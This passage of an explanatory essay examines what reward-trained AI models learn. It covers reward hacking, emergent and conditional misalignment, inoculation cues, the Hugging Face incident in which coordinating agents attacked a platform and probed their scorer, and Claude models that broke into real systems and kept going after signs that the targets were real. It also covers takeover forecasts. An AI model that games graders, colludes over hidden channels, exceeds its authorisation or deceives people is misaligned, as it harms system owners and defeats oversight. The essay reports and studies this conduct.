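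Azarbal describes a related method, recontextualization, for models that learn from rewards. Researchers ask a model to behave well, collect its answers, and reinforce those answers under a prompt that is more tolerant of bad behaviour. The model should learn to behave well without being asked. This reverses the perfect-labels experiment by replacing the instruction to cheat with an instruction to behave well.

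### Habits that spread and come back

A model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct may start to misbehave more generally. Models trained to write insecure code, for instance, may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how cheating can spread in a similar way. A model that has exploited one weak test may learn to look for whatever it can get a grader to reward. In some cases it may even pretend to have the goals its developers want.

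This spread is hard to explain by which behaviours earned high scores, because many of the later behaviours never occurred in training. They might share a cause with the trained habit, much as some of the same genes affected both the mice's running and their body size.

Adding an instruction during training can limit the spread of misconduct. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which studies three models and three sets of harmful examples, explains that the instruction reduces general misconduct by tying it to particular wording. But the misconduct can return if someone uses that wording, or something close to it, again.

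*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1. The researchers trained eight copies on insecure code, with an instruction telling the model that it was "a malicious, evil assistant", and compared them with the original model and with copies trained on secure code. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers under several prompts, including a harmless one. A developer who tested them only without a prompt could easily have concluded that the method had worked.

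*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), by another team, used a made-up word as the cue. Models learned to associate bad behaviour with the word, which meant a kind of quarantine. On questions like those in training, a measure of misalignment rose from 0.21 under an ordinary prompt to 0.51 with a cue about quarantine, 0.43 with one about simulation and 0.38 with one about a sandbox (an isolated computer system for tests). On less familiar questions, it rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.37. Saying that the model was *not* in such a setting often still brought out the bad behaviour, so the models were responding to the word more than to its meaning.

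### Which target predicted the results

We can now compare the predictions an observer would have made by assuming that each system would want a high score, repeat the behaviour that earned it, or have the goal the researchers intended.

| Training | Wants a high score | Repeats rewarded behaviour | Has the intended goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the end | Goes to the moved coin | Runs right, or goes to the coin | Goes to the moved coin | Ran right |
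| Coin moved in some levels | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Mostly went to the coin |
| Honest answers, with the instruction to cheat removed | Answers honestly | Answers honestly, or thinks about tests and sometimes cheats | Answers honestly | Cheated more in two of four models |
| Cheating answers, with an instruction to cheat added | Depends on what it thinks graders want | Cheats, or cheats only when asked | Solves the problem | Cheated less once the instruction was gone |
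| Insecure code, with an instruction to be evil added | Depends on what it thinks graders want | Misbehaves always, or only after certain cues | Behaves well under a harmless prompt | Misbehaved under some harmless prompts |

Predictions based on the intended goal were right in the second and fourth rows and wrong in the others. The prediction that systems want a high score failed in the first and third rows and was too vague to test in the last two. The models in the last three rows learned by imitating examples, so for them a high score means a close match to the examples. Predictions based on rewarded behaviour include the right answer in every row, but only because most of them contain two answers. The observer had the same difficulty with the sweet drink, when several names for a drive fitted everything she had seen.

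Some researchers did better than the table suggests, because they predicted results beforehand. Turner had proposed that perfect labels might still teach a model to cheat, reasoning that reward strengthens whatever thoughts precede an answer. Turner admits that this prediction was not precise, and other researchers replied that people had worried for years about systems that score well for the wrong reasons. Wichers and colleagues made a more precise prediction, since they could rank instructions before training and expect the higher-ranked ones to work better. Both predictions relied on an idea of how training changes a network, and the researchers could make them without deciding whether the target was the score or the behaviour.

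The experiments also support Turner's earlier claim that a system trained with rewards will not necessarily want reward, though none rules out that a more capable system would come to want it.

### Agents that studied their scorer

Some evidence comes from an accident, under conditions the developers did not choose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

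METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the solutions, but many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so real solutions would have been of little use to them.

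The agents had already worked out the answers that the scorer expected. They did not submit them because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to satisfy this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

This looks like strong evidence that the agents wanted a high score, but it also fits agents that had merely learned, over many training tasks, to get round whatever kept them from passing. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so some of this conduct may have been habit. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced this conduct.

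Some agents also tried experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would produce useful information for the group, and METR found a general inclination to help "peers". This seems to count against a purely selfish desire for a high score. However, the recruiting agents often picked agents with little time left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. An agent in that position might cooperate whether it cared about its peers or only about passing.

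More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused. An account of what training produced would have to explain that agent's refusal too.

### Agents that would not stop

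Anthropic also had to change its account of why its Claude models had acted as they did. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first reported that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

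By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and withdrawn this explanation as too strong. The explanation had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation. The new assessment identified recklessness, meaning that the models kept pursuing a task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

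The clearest evidence of bias comes from a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment only about 1 percent of the time.

Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. At one of these points, with stronger signs that its target was real, the model admitted this possibility in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but its actions hardly changed. When a message stated plainly that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

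Reminders about which systems the task covered had a similar effect. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and never when there was no reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

None of the three targets easily explains this behavior. A model that wanted to pass by any means would have had no obvious reason to stop when it learned that the system was real, while one that fully shared its developers' goals would have stopped much sooner. A habit of persisting with tasks fits better, but only if a recent and unambiguous instruction can override the habit, which nobody knew before Anthropic ran these tests.

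The models also differed in what they did once they recognised they were dealing with something real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. A third model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the incident.

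### What an incident leaves out

Anthropic's reruns are controlled experiments, since the same model continues from the same point with different evidence. They can show which features of a situation made the model persist, but not which part of its training made it behave that way, because every copy had the same training.

To answer that, researchers would have to train two versions of a model that differ in one respect and put both in the same situation. *Steering RL Training* (2025) does this on a small scale, comparing models trained in an environment with a loophole that allowed cheating with a model trained in the same environment without the loophole. If only the models trained with the loophole cheat later, the loophole is probably the cause. Nobody has a comparison version of the Hugging Face agents that was trained without scorers it could fool.

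Anthropic searched its training records for a cause and found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the scores had not directly encouraged it. Adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test that the models had not trained on, so the effect of that training carried over as intended. This result is better evidence about training than the incidents are, because Anthropic could compare models with and without the added training.

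An incident is also a poor guide to how often something would happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four, but hardly any of those transcripts can have put a model in the same position. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Even these figures are uncertain, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated.

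Before its own investigation, METR had called for independent studies of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask which "motives" drove the agents and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The investigations so far have made progress on the first question. The first explanations were the simplest, that the agents wanted the answers in one case and that Claude was confused in the other, and closer study replaced both. Later studies might replace the current explanations too.

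### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who used animal breeding as a hopeful comparison in 2022, was much more worried by November 2026. He helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In a lecture partly transcribed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

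The physicist's question about such a forecast would be what mechanism produces it, and part of Christiano's answer was about scores.

 

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton are concerned that training on ratings gives a system an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was another test of Claude, by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent used deception when a person was in its way. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, so the motive may not have been the same in all these cases.

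The warning draws on the same incidents, so it is not separate evidence about what the agents wanted. The forecast also depends on much besides motives. Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano's reasons included a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers do not slow down, and the danger that someone could steal a powerful system from a company trying to delay its use. Someone could fully agree with Christiano about scores and still give a lower figure, for example because they expect slower progress.

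In a summary of the interview, Patel adds that better graders and fewer loopholes should help for the next few generations of models, but that Christiano doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The experiments suggest one reason better grading has limits. In CoinRun the score was already correct, but the agent learned to seek coins only after the researchers moved some of them.
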